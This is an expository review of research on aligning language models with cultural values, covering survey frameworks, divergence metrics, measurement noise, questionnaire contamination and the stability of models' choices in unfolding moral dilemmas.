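# Research gaps in aligning language models with values across cultures: stability over time, representation of younger and non-Western people, and interpretability

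## What does it mean to align a language model with the values of different cultures?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. People in almost every country now ask these programs questions, some of them moral or political, such as whether to report a dishonest colleague, what a grown child owes an ageing parent, or how far a government may limit speech. Value alignment is the effort to make a model's answers and conduct fit human values. People disagree about values, partly along national, religious and generational lines, so anyone who attempts this has to decide whose values the answers should fit. Research on this problem is called cultural value alignment.

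Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, define alignment with a culture's values as a model's ability to respond, across many culturally sensitive situations, in line with "the distribution of value-grounded judgments within a target cultural community". People in any country disagree about matters such as divorce and obedience to parents, so a model that always repeats the majority view reflects only the largest group there, rather than the full distribution. Most studies use a narrower proxy, the answers of a national sample to a fixed questionnaire.

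In November 2025, Liu, Gu and colleagues, a group led from Wuhan University of Science and Technology, published *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*. Among other research gaps, they reported that models' ethical decisions are not stable over time, that younger people and non-Western values are under-represented, and that alignment methods are too hard to interpret. How serious these gaps are depends largely on what counts as a match between a model's values and a culture's, and on what "stable" means.

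### How a model comes by its answers

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the program processes an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about divorce, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Any moral views it reproduces at this stage come from the mix of people, languages and periods in the text.

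In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good replies, and it learns to reply. In preference training, which comes after that, people compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these picks to give any answer a single score. The developer then trains the language model further so that its answers score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers have another model make the comparisons according to written principles, and some methods do without the reward model. Instruction tuning and preference training together make up post-training. Companies that publish their models often release both the base model and the post-trained one, with "Instruct" in the name of the latter, which lets researchers compare them.

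When a trained model is asked a moral question without being given a role, it gives its default answer, which shows the views an ordinary user meets without asking for them. Researchers can also use persona prompting, which means first telling the model to speak as a particular kind of person. For example, in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the role of "an average person from" each of 20 countries. Such answers show how well a model can imitate a group, but a model may imitate Egyptians passably even if its default answers resemble those of hardly anyone in Egypt.

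### What researchers measure a model against

The measures of cultural values used in this work come almost entirely from social science that is older than language models. The most common is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has given a shared questionnaire to samples of residents in over 120 countries, in waves since 1981, according to *WVS World Values Survey*, a page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, which conducts the American round. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Together with a sister survey in Europe, it covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish this year, but the seventh is still the standard one to use. For example, *Aligned but Flattened* (September 2026) trains and tests its models on seventh-wave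 answers, which were mostly given between four and nine years ago.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed such answers into a cultural map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes as the degree to which people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. Each country is one point on the map. A researcher can place a model on the same map and measure its distance from a country such as Jordan, but a single point doesn't show how Jordanians differ among themselves.

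Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist, worked with motives where the WVS works largely with opinions. His theory names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, so that neighbours tend to go together and opposites compete. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries and reports something awkward for anyone who wants to use the theory to tell cultures apart. Individuals differ substantially in their priorities, yet the average priorities of most societal groups fall in a similar order. A model that had learned only this common order would look tolerably aligned with many societies at once. (A later version, set out in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), divides the circle into 19 values; studies of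 language models mostly keep to the ten.)

Geert Hofstede describes countries along six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism against collectivism, masculinity against femininity (roughly, competition against care), long-term against short-term orientation, and indulgence against restraint. Each runs from about 0 to 100. Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* notes that the scores come from comparisons between countries. They are therefore relative, and it makes little sense to give one to an individual. The questionnaire behind them has 24 items, such as how important it is to have a boss one can respect.

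Moral Foundations Theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, sorts the concerns behind people's moral judgements into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. Research on language models mostly uses these foundations as labels. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) assigns a foundation to each of the two options in a dilemma and counts how often a model favours each foundation. The result is a profile of the model, but finding out whether it matches the profile of any population would require collecting the same choices from people.

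Wu and colleagues caution that both frameworks they use, Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, favour Western moral concepts and may miss ideas such as the Confucian *ren* (humaneness) or the southern African *ubuntu* (being a person through others). Yao and colleagues gave Schwartz's questionnaire to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, then had them rank the values at stake in concrete situations. A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities also depended on the topic. Participants ranked conformity above self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but far below it in choices about their own lives. The weak predictions may be partly due to the method, since a language model translated the participants' own value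 words into Schwartz's ten categories. Still, a model could reproduce a country's questionnaire answers perfectly and be a poor guide to what people there would do in a particular situation, such as when a parent is sick.

### How a match becomes a number

The simplest score is a distance between averages. Sukiennik and colleagues computed each model's position on Hofstede's six dimensions and compared it with the country's published scores. They found that whatever country they named, the models' answers crowded towards the middle of the scales. India then came out as the best-matched country, because India itself lies close to the world average. To correct for this they divide one distance by another:

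deviation ratio = (distance of the country from the world average) ÷ (distance of the model from the country)

If a country lies 30 points from the world average and a model misses the country by 15, the ratio is 2. If a country lies only 5 points from the average and the model misses it by 5, the ratio is 1, even though the model landed closer. A model therefore scores higher by moving away from the world average toward the country's. But the ratio only compares averages, so it doesn't measure whether the model reproduces the disagreement within a country.

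For that, researchers compare whole distributions. They first need one from the model, and obtain it by asking the same question many times and counting, by reading off the probability the model assigns to each answer option, or by pooling the answers of many personas. Then they compute how far it lies from the human one. The basic measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write *p* for the share of people who choose each answer and *q* for the model's share. Then

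KL(P‖Q) = Σ *p* · log(*p*/*q*), summed over the answers.

KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as the model gives lower probability to answers that people often choose. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. The measure is inconvenient because swapping P and Q changes its value, and because it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose.

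The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both. It takes the midpoint M between the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it:

JSD(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

In bits it always lies between 0 and 1, so many studies report "1 − JSD", where 1 stands for a perfect match.

In a hypothetical country, 50 per cent of people choose the first of three answers to a question, 30 per cent the second and 20 per cent the third. A model gives the first answer 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent. Because it never gives the third, the KL divergence of the country from the model is infinite. The midpoint of the two distributions is 70/20/10. The country diverges from it by 0.092 nats and the model by 0.157. The average of these, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), is about 0.12 nats, or 0.18 bits, so 1 − JSD is about 0.82. That score looks good,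 even though the model nearly always gives the same answer and leaves out the one chosen by a fifth of the population. Comparing other hypothetical models with the same country helps to put the score in context.

| Model's answers (per cent) | JSD (bits) | 1 − JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 (picks at random) | 0.02 | 0.98 |

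A model that always gives the least popular answer still scores 0.39, and one that answers at random scores highest because this country is fairly evenly divided. A value of 1 − JSD therefore means little without a baseline such as random answering. The score also depends on the unit, and in nats the 90/10/0 model would score 0.88.

In practice, models' answers often vary too little. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that when models answer World Values Survey questions on behalf of a country, their answers are much less diverse than those of its people. *Aligned but Flattened* reports that training which raises cultural alignment scores can also make answers less diverse.

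### The 2025 audit

Liu and colleagues present their work as a platform for auditing Chinese and Western models, with four components. The Ethical Dilemma Corpus is a set of 1,730 dilemmas meant to show whether a model's moral choices are stable. The Diversity-Enhanced Framework has a model play many virtual survey participants, with varied prompts and settings, and compares the pooled answers with American and Chinese survey data. First-token probability alignment fine-tunes a model so that the probabilities it gives to the answer options approach the shares of people in a country who chose each option. The Multi-stage Reasoning framework, or MARK, has a model reason through a simulated person's personality type and stresses before it answers, which is meant to make the answer explainable.

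Liu and colleagues conclude that models from both regions have unstable value systems and under-represent people under 29, and that larger models do not reliably fit a culture better. The paper is better understood as a synthesis than as one large experiment on more than 20 models. Liu and colleagues write that the platform organises existing tools "derived from team member publications" and related work, and most of the results are reprints or adaptations. The dilemmas come from *Right vs. Right* (2024), by Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, who are outside the team. The other three components come from earlier papers that team members wrote or co-wrote: one on the Diversity-Enhanced Framework; Cao, Liu and colleagues' *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), on first-token alignment; and Liu, Li and colleagues' *Beyond Demographics*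 (2025), on MARK.

When the audit and an earlier paper agree, they usually report the same measurement, so they should be counted as one result, though this does not make the findings wrong. No single set of models was tested on all four components. The results for first-token alignment come from small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen, and those for MARK come from GLM-4-Air, GPT-4o and Doubao 1.5 Pro, so a contrast between "Chinese" and "Western" models often depends on the few models a given paper tested. One of the audit's main examples of the Chinese approach, Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, is an American model with extra Chinese training. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and their makers have since replaced them.

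The reporting is also imprecise in places. Liu and colleagues give scores as 1 − JSD without stating the formula or the base of the logarithm. They find that Mistral models fit both American and Chinese survey answers significantly better than Llama 3 models, but they label the test a t-test in the table and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test in the text. The work covers only two countries and two languages, as they acknowledge. The list of gaps is still a useful agenda, but the audit's evidence that the gaps exist is only as strong as the separate studies it is based on.

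### What "stable over time" can mean

The audit also uses the same terms for several properties that need different tests. The simplest is whether a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same words. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Yuan and colleagues, like Sukiennik and colleagues, set it to zero, so the model picks the most likely word each time. Their studies therefore show almost nothing about the variation that an ordinary user might see.

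A model can answer the same prompt identically every time and still change its choice when the options are reordered, so stability under rewording is a separate property. Yuan and colleagues put each dilemma to a model in four forms: choose between two actions, choose between them in reverse order, judge whether one action is better than the other, and answer that same question with the actions reversed.

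A model's choices can also change between steps within a conversation. In an example from Wu and colleagues, someone desperate for money finds a wallet and must decide whether to return it. A stranger then claims the wallet but seems not to know it, and in the last step the stranger pulls a knife. The input at each step includes the model's earlier choices, and their effect on the next choice is called path dependence. Change is not obviously a defect here, since most people would also reconsider on seeing the knife. Liu and colleagues call stability across such steps "temporal stability", although the corpus they name for it consists of single dilemmas and the five-step results they describe correspond to those of Wu and colleagues.

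Models change over months and years only through new versions. Drift is a change in the answers to the same questions between two dates, two releases or two rounds of training. The "longitudinal analysis" by Liu and colleagues compares one generation of models with another, which is relevant to progress in the industry but does not follow any single product through its updates.

People's values also change. The World Values Survey reports that although countries have kept "astoundingly stable" positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, populations that grow richer, better educated and longer-lived shift towards secular and self-expression values. *Cultural map changing over time* (2015), an earlier note from the survey, also describes each country's location on the map as changing from wave to wave. A model fitted exactly to a country's 2018 answers and never updated would pass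 every test of constancy but gradually stop matching the values of the people who live there.

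## Can survey questions show what a model values?

The scores described so far are based on a model's answers to set questions, and researchers treat those answers as evidence of something lasting in the model. But each answer depends on at least three things: chance, the wording of the request, and the model's underlying tendency. For example, a model may rate the importance of God at 8 when asked to answer as "an average person" and at 5 as "a typical individual". Only the underlying tendency, which is what remains after a researcher has allowed for chance and wording, could reasonably count as a value.

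Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the chance from a model's answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero still produced 80 different texts, because of the way servers group requests. Temperature zero can also make a slight lean look like a conviction, because a model that leans 60 to 40 towards "yes" will answer "yes" nearly every time.

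### Measuring the noise

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to put a size on each part. They took the ten survey items behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which cover matters such as trust, God, abortion and national pride, and put them in English to twelve models. Each item went out under 30 different instructions: ten descriptions of the respondent, from "an average human being" to "a world citizen", each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. To isolate chance, they also repeated one neutral instruction with ten random seeds (the numbers that start a computer's random draws). They then computed, for each model and question,

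noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompts) ÷ spread between models,

where each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose a model's answers to a ten-point question have a spread of 0.3 across seeds and 0.9 across prompts, while the average answers of the twelve models have a spread of 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9)/1.0 = 1.2. Above 1, asking once cannot reliably tell the model apart from the average of the panel.

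Of the 120 model-question pairs, 117 had enough answers to score. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42 per cent) and exceeded 2 in 14. The worst ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B, a model developed for Arabic speakers, on the question of whether abortion is justifiable.

| Model | Items with a ratio above 1 | Position on the map (self-expression, secular-rational) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 of 10 | 1.81, 3.96 |
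| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 1.28, 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 10 | 6.05, −1.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 10 | 3.66, −1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 10 | 3.66, 0.18 |
| Yi-6B | 9 of 10 | 3.28, 0.53 |
| AceGPT-7B | 4 of 9 | none |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4 of 8 | none |

Nguyen and Ahmad do not know why GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version, but they suspect that it words its answers in more varied ways, which their software may have read as different answers. Qwen2.5-3B's answers hardly varied, yet it scored far above most of the panel on the secular-rational axis. Consistent answers can still be a poor measure of anything cultural, and Nguyen and Ahmad describe their ratio only as a test of reliability.

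Changes in tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a shift comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Individual answers could be less stable than a model's overall record suggests. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different number under 25 of the 29 other prompts than it did under the first.

Two models have no position because a position requires all ten answers. Llama 3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride. Safety training is most likely to make a model decline contested questions, which are also among the most useful for telling cultures apart. Dropping the refusals therefore removes the most informative items, while counting them as zero spread makes a model look perfectly stable on questions it never answered.

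Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT-7B had refused to answer the original item. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's wording.

### How far to trust the ratio

The denominator is the spread between models, so it depends on which models are in the panel. Twelve near-identical models would produce high ratios even if each were quite steady. The spread between models is also the wrong comparison for the question people usually ask, which is whether a model is closer to Jordan or to Sweden. That question calls for comparing the noise with differences between countries. If country averages on the example question had a spread of 2.0, the same model would score 0.6.

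The numerator also makes the test too harsh, because it simply adds the sources of noise together. Independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which in the example gives √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, just under the threshold. Nguyen and Ahmad call simple addition the conservative choice, but it gives an upper bound on the noise, which makes failures look more common.

More importantly, the ratio describes asking a question once, and researchers can ask it many times. If the effects of wording are independent, averaging over 30 prompts divides their spread by √30, or about 5.5, so 0.9 falls to 0.16. Averaging over ten seeds reduces 0.3 to 0.09. The model that failed at 1.2 now passes easily at about 0.26. For the same number of queries, varying the prompt helps much more than repeating it. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation by Žatuchin in which going from one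 repeat to twenty raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging does not remove the effect of wording when it pushes every answer the same way. An average over friendly prompts, for example, is a precise estimate only of how the model answers friendly prompts. The map positions in the study were already averages over ten descriptions of the respondent, and a change of tone still moved one of them by 2.4 units.

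The selection of models also limits the result. Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, and their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial models. The 0.46 is probably too low, because the set-up allowed little or no random variation in the commercial models, and none in Claude.

### Format, extrapolation and steering

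*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares the effect of question format with the differences between countries, a comparison missing above. The researchers gave five large models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center that people in 15 countries had answered. They then changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

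They also looked for values in how models judged job applicants' cover letters, rather than in questionnaire answers. GPT-4o rewrote the letters in opposite cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then judged the pairs under varying conditions. Requiring the models to give reasons before rating shifted the average preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, the largest effect in the experiment, but hardly affected power distance (0.015). Explaining a judgement can change people's judgements too, but an effect this uneven across dimensions would be hard to remove with a standard correction.

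Many studies test a model on a few cultural dimensions and then describe its alignment with a culture as a whole. To test whether a few dimensions are enough, Khan and colleagues had each model answer Hofstede's questionnaire while impersonating 13 countries. They grouped the 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by every smaller set of dimensions. With only a few dimensions, the groupings matched the full one about as well as chance. As they added more, the match rose above 0.8, where 1 is identical. Some of that rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five of the six dimensions shares most of its data with the full one. The human country scores showed the same pattern, so the problem is less a defect of the models than a limit of Hofstede's dimensions. Even if two countries are equally individualist, we can't infer much about how similar they are on the other dimensions.

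To test steering, the researchers told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions, and no change to the models, the figure fell to 1.94. Even then, on this measure, countries were closer to each other on average than the models were to the countries they were told to represent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a country's figures summarise many respondents while a model picks one of four options, and a single pick tends to be further from an average than averages are from each other.

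### Ratings, choices and free text

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The claim was based on forced choices between saving people in one country and saving people in another. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option to similar comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time, for all pairs of 11 countries. Without the option, a ranking of countries reappeared. They attribute the ranking largely to the forced-choice format. Their experiment cannot rule out another explanation, that training taught GPT-4o to choose the even-handed option whenever there is one and the forced choices show what it would do in a task without one.

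Forced choice is one of several ways to measure a model's values, and they agree only partly. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models on the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated each possible response by itself, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a free answer. Each format produced a ranking of Schwartz's ten values. Among the 17 model set-ups with complete data, the median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free text, and 0.43 for ratings and free text. In one situation, GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, preferred another response in every direct comparison, and wrote mostly about safety and legal options in its free answer.

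A model's ratings and choices thus agree fairly well, but what it writes unprompted matches them less closely. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), notes that values from questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended conversation. Scoring may explain some of the gap, because another program has to identify the values expressed in free text. Chetvergov and colleagues tried five such programs, which gave considerably different results, and no model met their standard for claiming that ratings and text express the same values. Standard questionnaires may match free text even less well. Didenko and colleagues report, from the same project, a median correlation of 0.04 between a model's answers to a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and its free text. This result matters most because ordinary users mostly receive free text, but it comes from only 14 models.

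On agreement scales, models may also agree with statements regardless of their content. Personality tests include reversed items, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry a lot" and disagree with "I rarely worry". *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares the two kinds of item in 56 models and nearly 21,000 people. In people, average scores on the two kinds are strongly negatively correlated, between −0.69 and −0.82 according to Didenko and colleagues. In models the correlation is positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agree with one statement tend to agree with its opposite. These are personality items, but any values questionnaire without reversed items could make a habit of agreeing look like a coherent set of values.

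### Questions the model has seen before

Questionnaires, their scoring rules and their published results are widely available on the web, and models train on web text. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires, including one for Schwartz's values and one for moral foundations. When they hid the key word of an item, the models supplied it 39 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 per cent of the time. Models almost perfectly matched items to the traits those items measure. When asked to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by about 0.1 points per item, compared with roughly 2 for random answers.

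Not all of this is memory, since a capable reader who had never seen the test could often guess the missing word or see what an item is about. When the models had to reproduce whole items, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a plain definition of the trait. The evidence is stronger that models recognise what a questionnaire measures and can produce whatever score someone wants, so their answers may reflect what looks good on the test.

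Contamination of the World Values Survey is plausible but still needs a direct test, because the survey was not among the four questionnaires. The risk is also different, since a model told to answer as an Egyptian could recall Egypt's published results and score well without being any better at advising an Egyptian user. Using recent data helps a little, which is the reason *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives for using recent waves of an American survey. Didenko and colleagues went further and had a model write 224 new scenarios, which experts then screened. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the new items on people.

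### Whether the items mean the same everywhere

Survey researchers also question whether people's answers are comparable across countries. A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each country. The weakest form, configural invariance, requires the same questions to group together everywhere. Metric invariance adds that each question must be equally closely tied to the underlying value, and scalar invariance adds that people who hold the value equally strongly must give the same answer on average, whatever their country. Comparing country averages, as a cultural map does, is safe only with scalar invariance. If "most people can be trusted" makes people think of neighbours in one country and strangers in another, the two averages measure different kinds of trust.

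Alemán and Woods concluded in 2016 that the World Values Survey's value orientations fail even the first two tests outside advanced post-industrial democracies. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which recounts this finding, uses the European Social Survey, whose value items have held up better. Welzel, one of the map's two creators, and several other researchers reply that strict invariance is too demanding a standard for useful comparison, and Meuleman and colleagues answer that ignoring it distorts results. This unresolved dispute matters for research on models because the survey measure is least secure in the countries where researchers most want to know whether models fall short. For example, a large distance between a model and Jordan may partly reflect how Jordanians understood the questions.

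A model's answers to different questions may also not correlate the way people's do. Among human respondents, for example, views on God and on abortion tend to be correlated. Most studies score each question separately, so they would not detect that a model's answers lack this correlation. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) proposes a measure that also compares the correlations between answers.

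### The results that hold up

The models still show a coarse Western lean. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, including four made in China. Their average position was 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had found for earlier GPT models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten American and ten Chinese models and also reports that American values persist in the Chinese ones. But on the map, "Western" means only one half of one axis, and on the other axis Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models span more than five units, from fairly traditional to extremely secular. The noise is too large to support a statement such as "this model is closest to Denmark", at least from a single prompt.

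Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean comes as much from using a ten-question English survey as from the training data, partly because the Arabic-oriented AceGPT-7B did not move towards Arab countries. This evidence is weak because AceGPT-7B had no position on the map, so we can't tell which way training moved it. They did not run the survey in other languages.

Comparisons between models are more robust than absolute scores. Didenko and colleagues gave their scenarios to twenty models while varying the topic and the model's role, and also tested eleven of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The models' rankings agreed across conditions more than chance would explain, even though the scores themselves changed. On average, models picked the more secular or emancipative option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 per cent when acting on a user's behalf.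 Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while some models in the middle moved by up to 14 places. However, the design is flawed because the answer options always appeared in the same order. Where a word-based check could identify the option that counted towards the score, it was the second one 91 per cent of the time, so a model that consistently preferred second options would appear consistently secular or emancipative. The study also did not vary the wording of its prompts.

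Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, make the strongest case that there is something stable to measure. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treated each model's answers as a distribution rather than a single point. They found that answers vary with the prompt, but around a stable centre. For most models, that centre is further from the nearest country than any two countries in the World Values Survey are from each other. If so, a model "closest to Sweden" may resemble Sweden about as little as it resembles any other country. The stable centre could still come partly from habits of answering, such as agreeing with most statements, and more queries of the same kind would only estimate those habits more precisely.

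## Do moral choices hold as a dilemma unfolds?

Someone may reasonably change their mind and hand over a lost wallet when threatened with a knife, but someone who changes their mind because the options were reordered probably had no firm view. We therefore learn little from a count of changed answers unless we know what changed between the questions.

### Adding outcomes to a single dilemma

A December 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues is now an early reference point. They had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet write 1,730 short dilemmas around four conflicts: truth versus loyalty, individual versus community, short term versus long term, and justice versus mercy. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, and she can urge him to confess or keep his secret. Twenty models answered each dilemma in four wordings.

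The models preferred truth to loyalty in 93.48 per cent of cases, the long term to the short term in 83.69 per cent, and the community to the individual in 72.37 per cent. These figures count only dilemmas that a model answered the same way in all four wordings, and they exclude the nine least consistent models. It is unclear whether the models preferred justice or mercy, because the results section gives 68.49 per cent for mercy and the summary gives the same figure for justice.

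Yuan and colleagues then added a bad consequence to the action each model had first chosen and a good one to the other action. GPT-4o switched choices in 5.6 per cent of cases and Qwen2-7B in 31.9 per cent. They interpret the larger models' low rates as a leaning towards deontology, the view that duties decide whether an action is right, whatever its results.

A model may also rarely switch because it pays little attention to the added sentences, or because it had already considered outcomes, as anyone who prefers long-term benefits to short-term ones presumably does. When the prompt said that the other value was more important, GPT-4o switched in 71.0 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83.1 per cent, so these models do take in added text. But that prompt told them what to prefer, whereas they have to weigh outcomes for themselves. Raising the stakes in small steps would show whether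 a model weighs outcomes at all, and asking it to restate the outcomes would show whether it had noticed them.

The high rates may be mostly noise. Qwen2-7B was one of the nine models that Yuan and colleagues had dropped for inconsistency, so it might have switched often no matter what they added. Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree, as these percentages of dilemmas show.

| Model | Choice differs when the options are reversed | Choice differs in at least one of four wordings | Switches when outcomes oppose its choice |
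|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.9 | 17.3 | 9–10 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.7 | 24.7 | 9–10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.3 | 22.3 | 9–10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 31.3 | 9–10 |

For Llama-3-70B, turning the outcomes against its choice had barely more effect than swapping the order of the options.

### Five steps instead of one

In May 2025, Wu and colleagues built a test in which each dilemma unfolds over five steps. The stakes rise along the way, and every step offers a choice between two actions. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 of these stories, and the researchers kept 3,302. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of the Chinese model GLM-4. From the second step on, the prompt included the earlier steps and the model's own earlier choices.

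Three language models labelled each action, by majority vote, with the moral foundation it served. Human graders who checked a sample found about 80 per cent of these labels appropriate, so the results below contain a fair amount of labelling error. Each model tested then received a preference score for each foundation at each step. The score is in effect the share of times the model chose that foundation when it was on offer, minus one half, so it runs from −0.5 (never chosen) to +0.5 (always chosen).

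Scores for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 for all nine models at all five steps, which means the models chose it 63 to 74 per cent of the time. Other scores moved more. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from +0.026 to +0.182, GPT-4o's score for liberty rose from −0.232 to −0.164, and GLM-4-Air's score for loyalty fell from −0.232 to −0.314.

Wu and colleagues state that every model kept the direction of its preference on every foundation throughout, but their figures for sanctity contradict this. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference went from +0.02 to −0.083, and they write elsewhere that most models weakened or reversed an initial preference for sanctity. Claude's reversal is small, from choosing sanctity 52 per cent of the time to about 42 per cent. They also conclude that the preference for care decreased as the dilemmas progressed, although they describe care as exceptionally stable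 in their results. It is safer to say that the models' preferences kept their direction on most values but changed in strength, by about 16 percentage points in the largest case given here.

They also ranked the nine models on each foundation and checked whether the ranking stayed the same from one step to the next. A rank correlation of 1 means the models kept their order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

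| Foundation | Steps 1 to 2 | Steps 4 to 5 | Average over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Care | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Sanctity | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Authority | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Loyalty | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

These correlations compare the models with one another and don't measure each model's stability. If all nine models' scores for sanctity fall by a similar amount, their order stays the same and the correlation remains high. If the nine scores are close together, small changes can reorder them and lower the correlation. With only nine models, the lower correlations are also very uncertain. The correlation of 0.37 for authority has a *p*-value of 0.32, so unrelated rankings would often produce one this strong by chance.

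### Has the model changed, or the question?

Every step in these stories is a new dilemma. In the fifth step of the wallet story, for example, a police officer demands the wallet. A model that defers to the officer does not necessarily value authority more than it did in the first step, when no officer was present. The content of the dilemma and the history of the conversation change together, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which of them caused a shift.

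The plot is also fixed in advance. A model's earlier choice appears in the record but doesn't affect what happens next, and the story sometimes contradicts it. For example, the third step begins with the narrator deciding to look for the wallet's owner, even if the model gave the wallet to a stranger in the second step. Such a test can't capture path dependence, in which an early compromise leads to a worse position.

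A researcher can separate the effect of a step's content from the effect of the earlier steps by presenting the same step with and without them. Suppose a model chooses fairness 53 per cent of the time at step 1 and 68 per cent at step 5, but 66 per cent when given step 5 alone. Then 13 of the 15 points come from the content of step 5, and two from the earlier steps. If the model chose fairness 54 per cent of the time when given step 5 alone, the earlier steps would account for nearly all of the shift.

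Wu and colleagues compared models given isolated steps with models given the history, but described the results only in words. They found that models given isolated steps favoured care and were less coherent across the story, while models given the history adapted and remained coherent. Without numbers, we can't tell how much of any shift in the models' scores is due to path dependence. Even with numbers, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of earlier choices from the effect of facts supplied in the earlier steps. A cleaner test would keep the whole story and change only the recorded choice.

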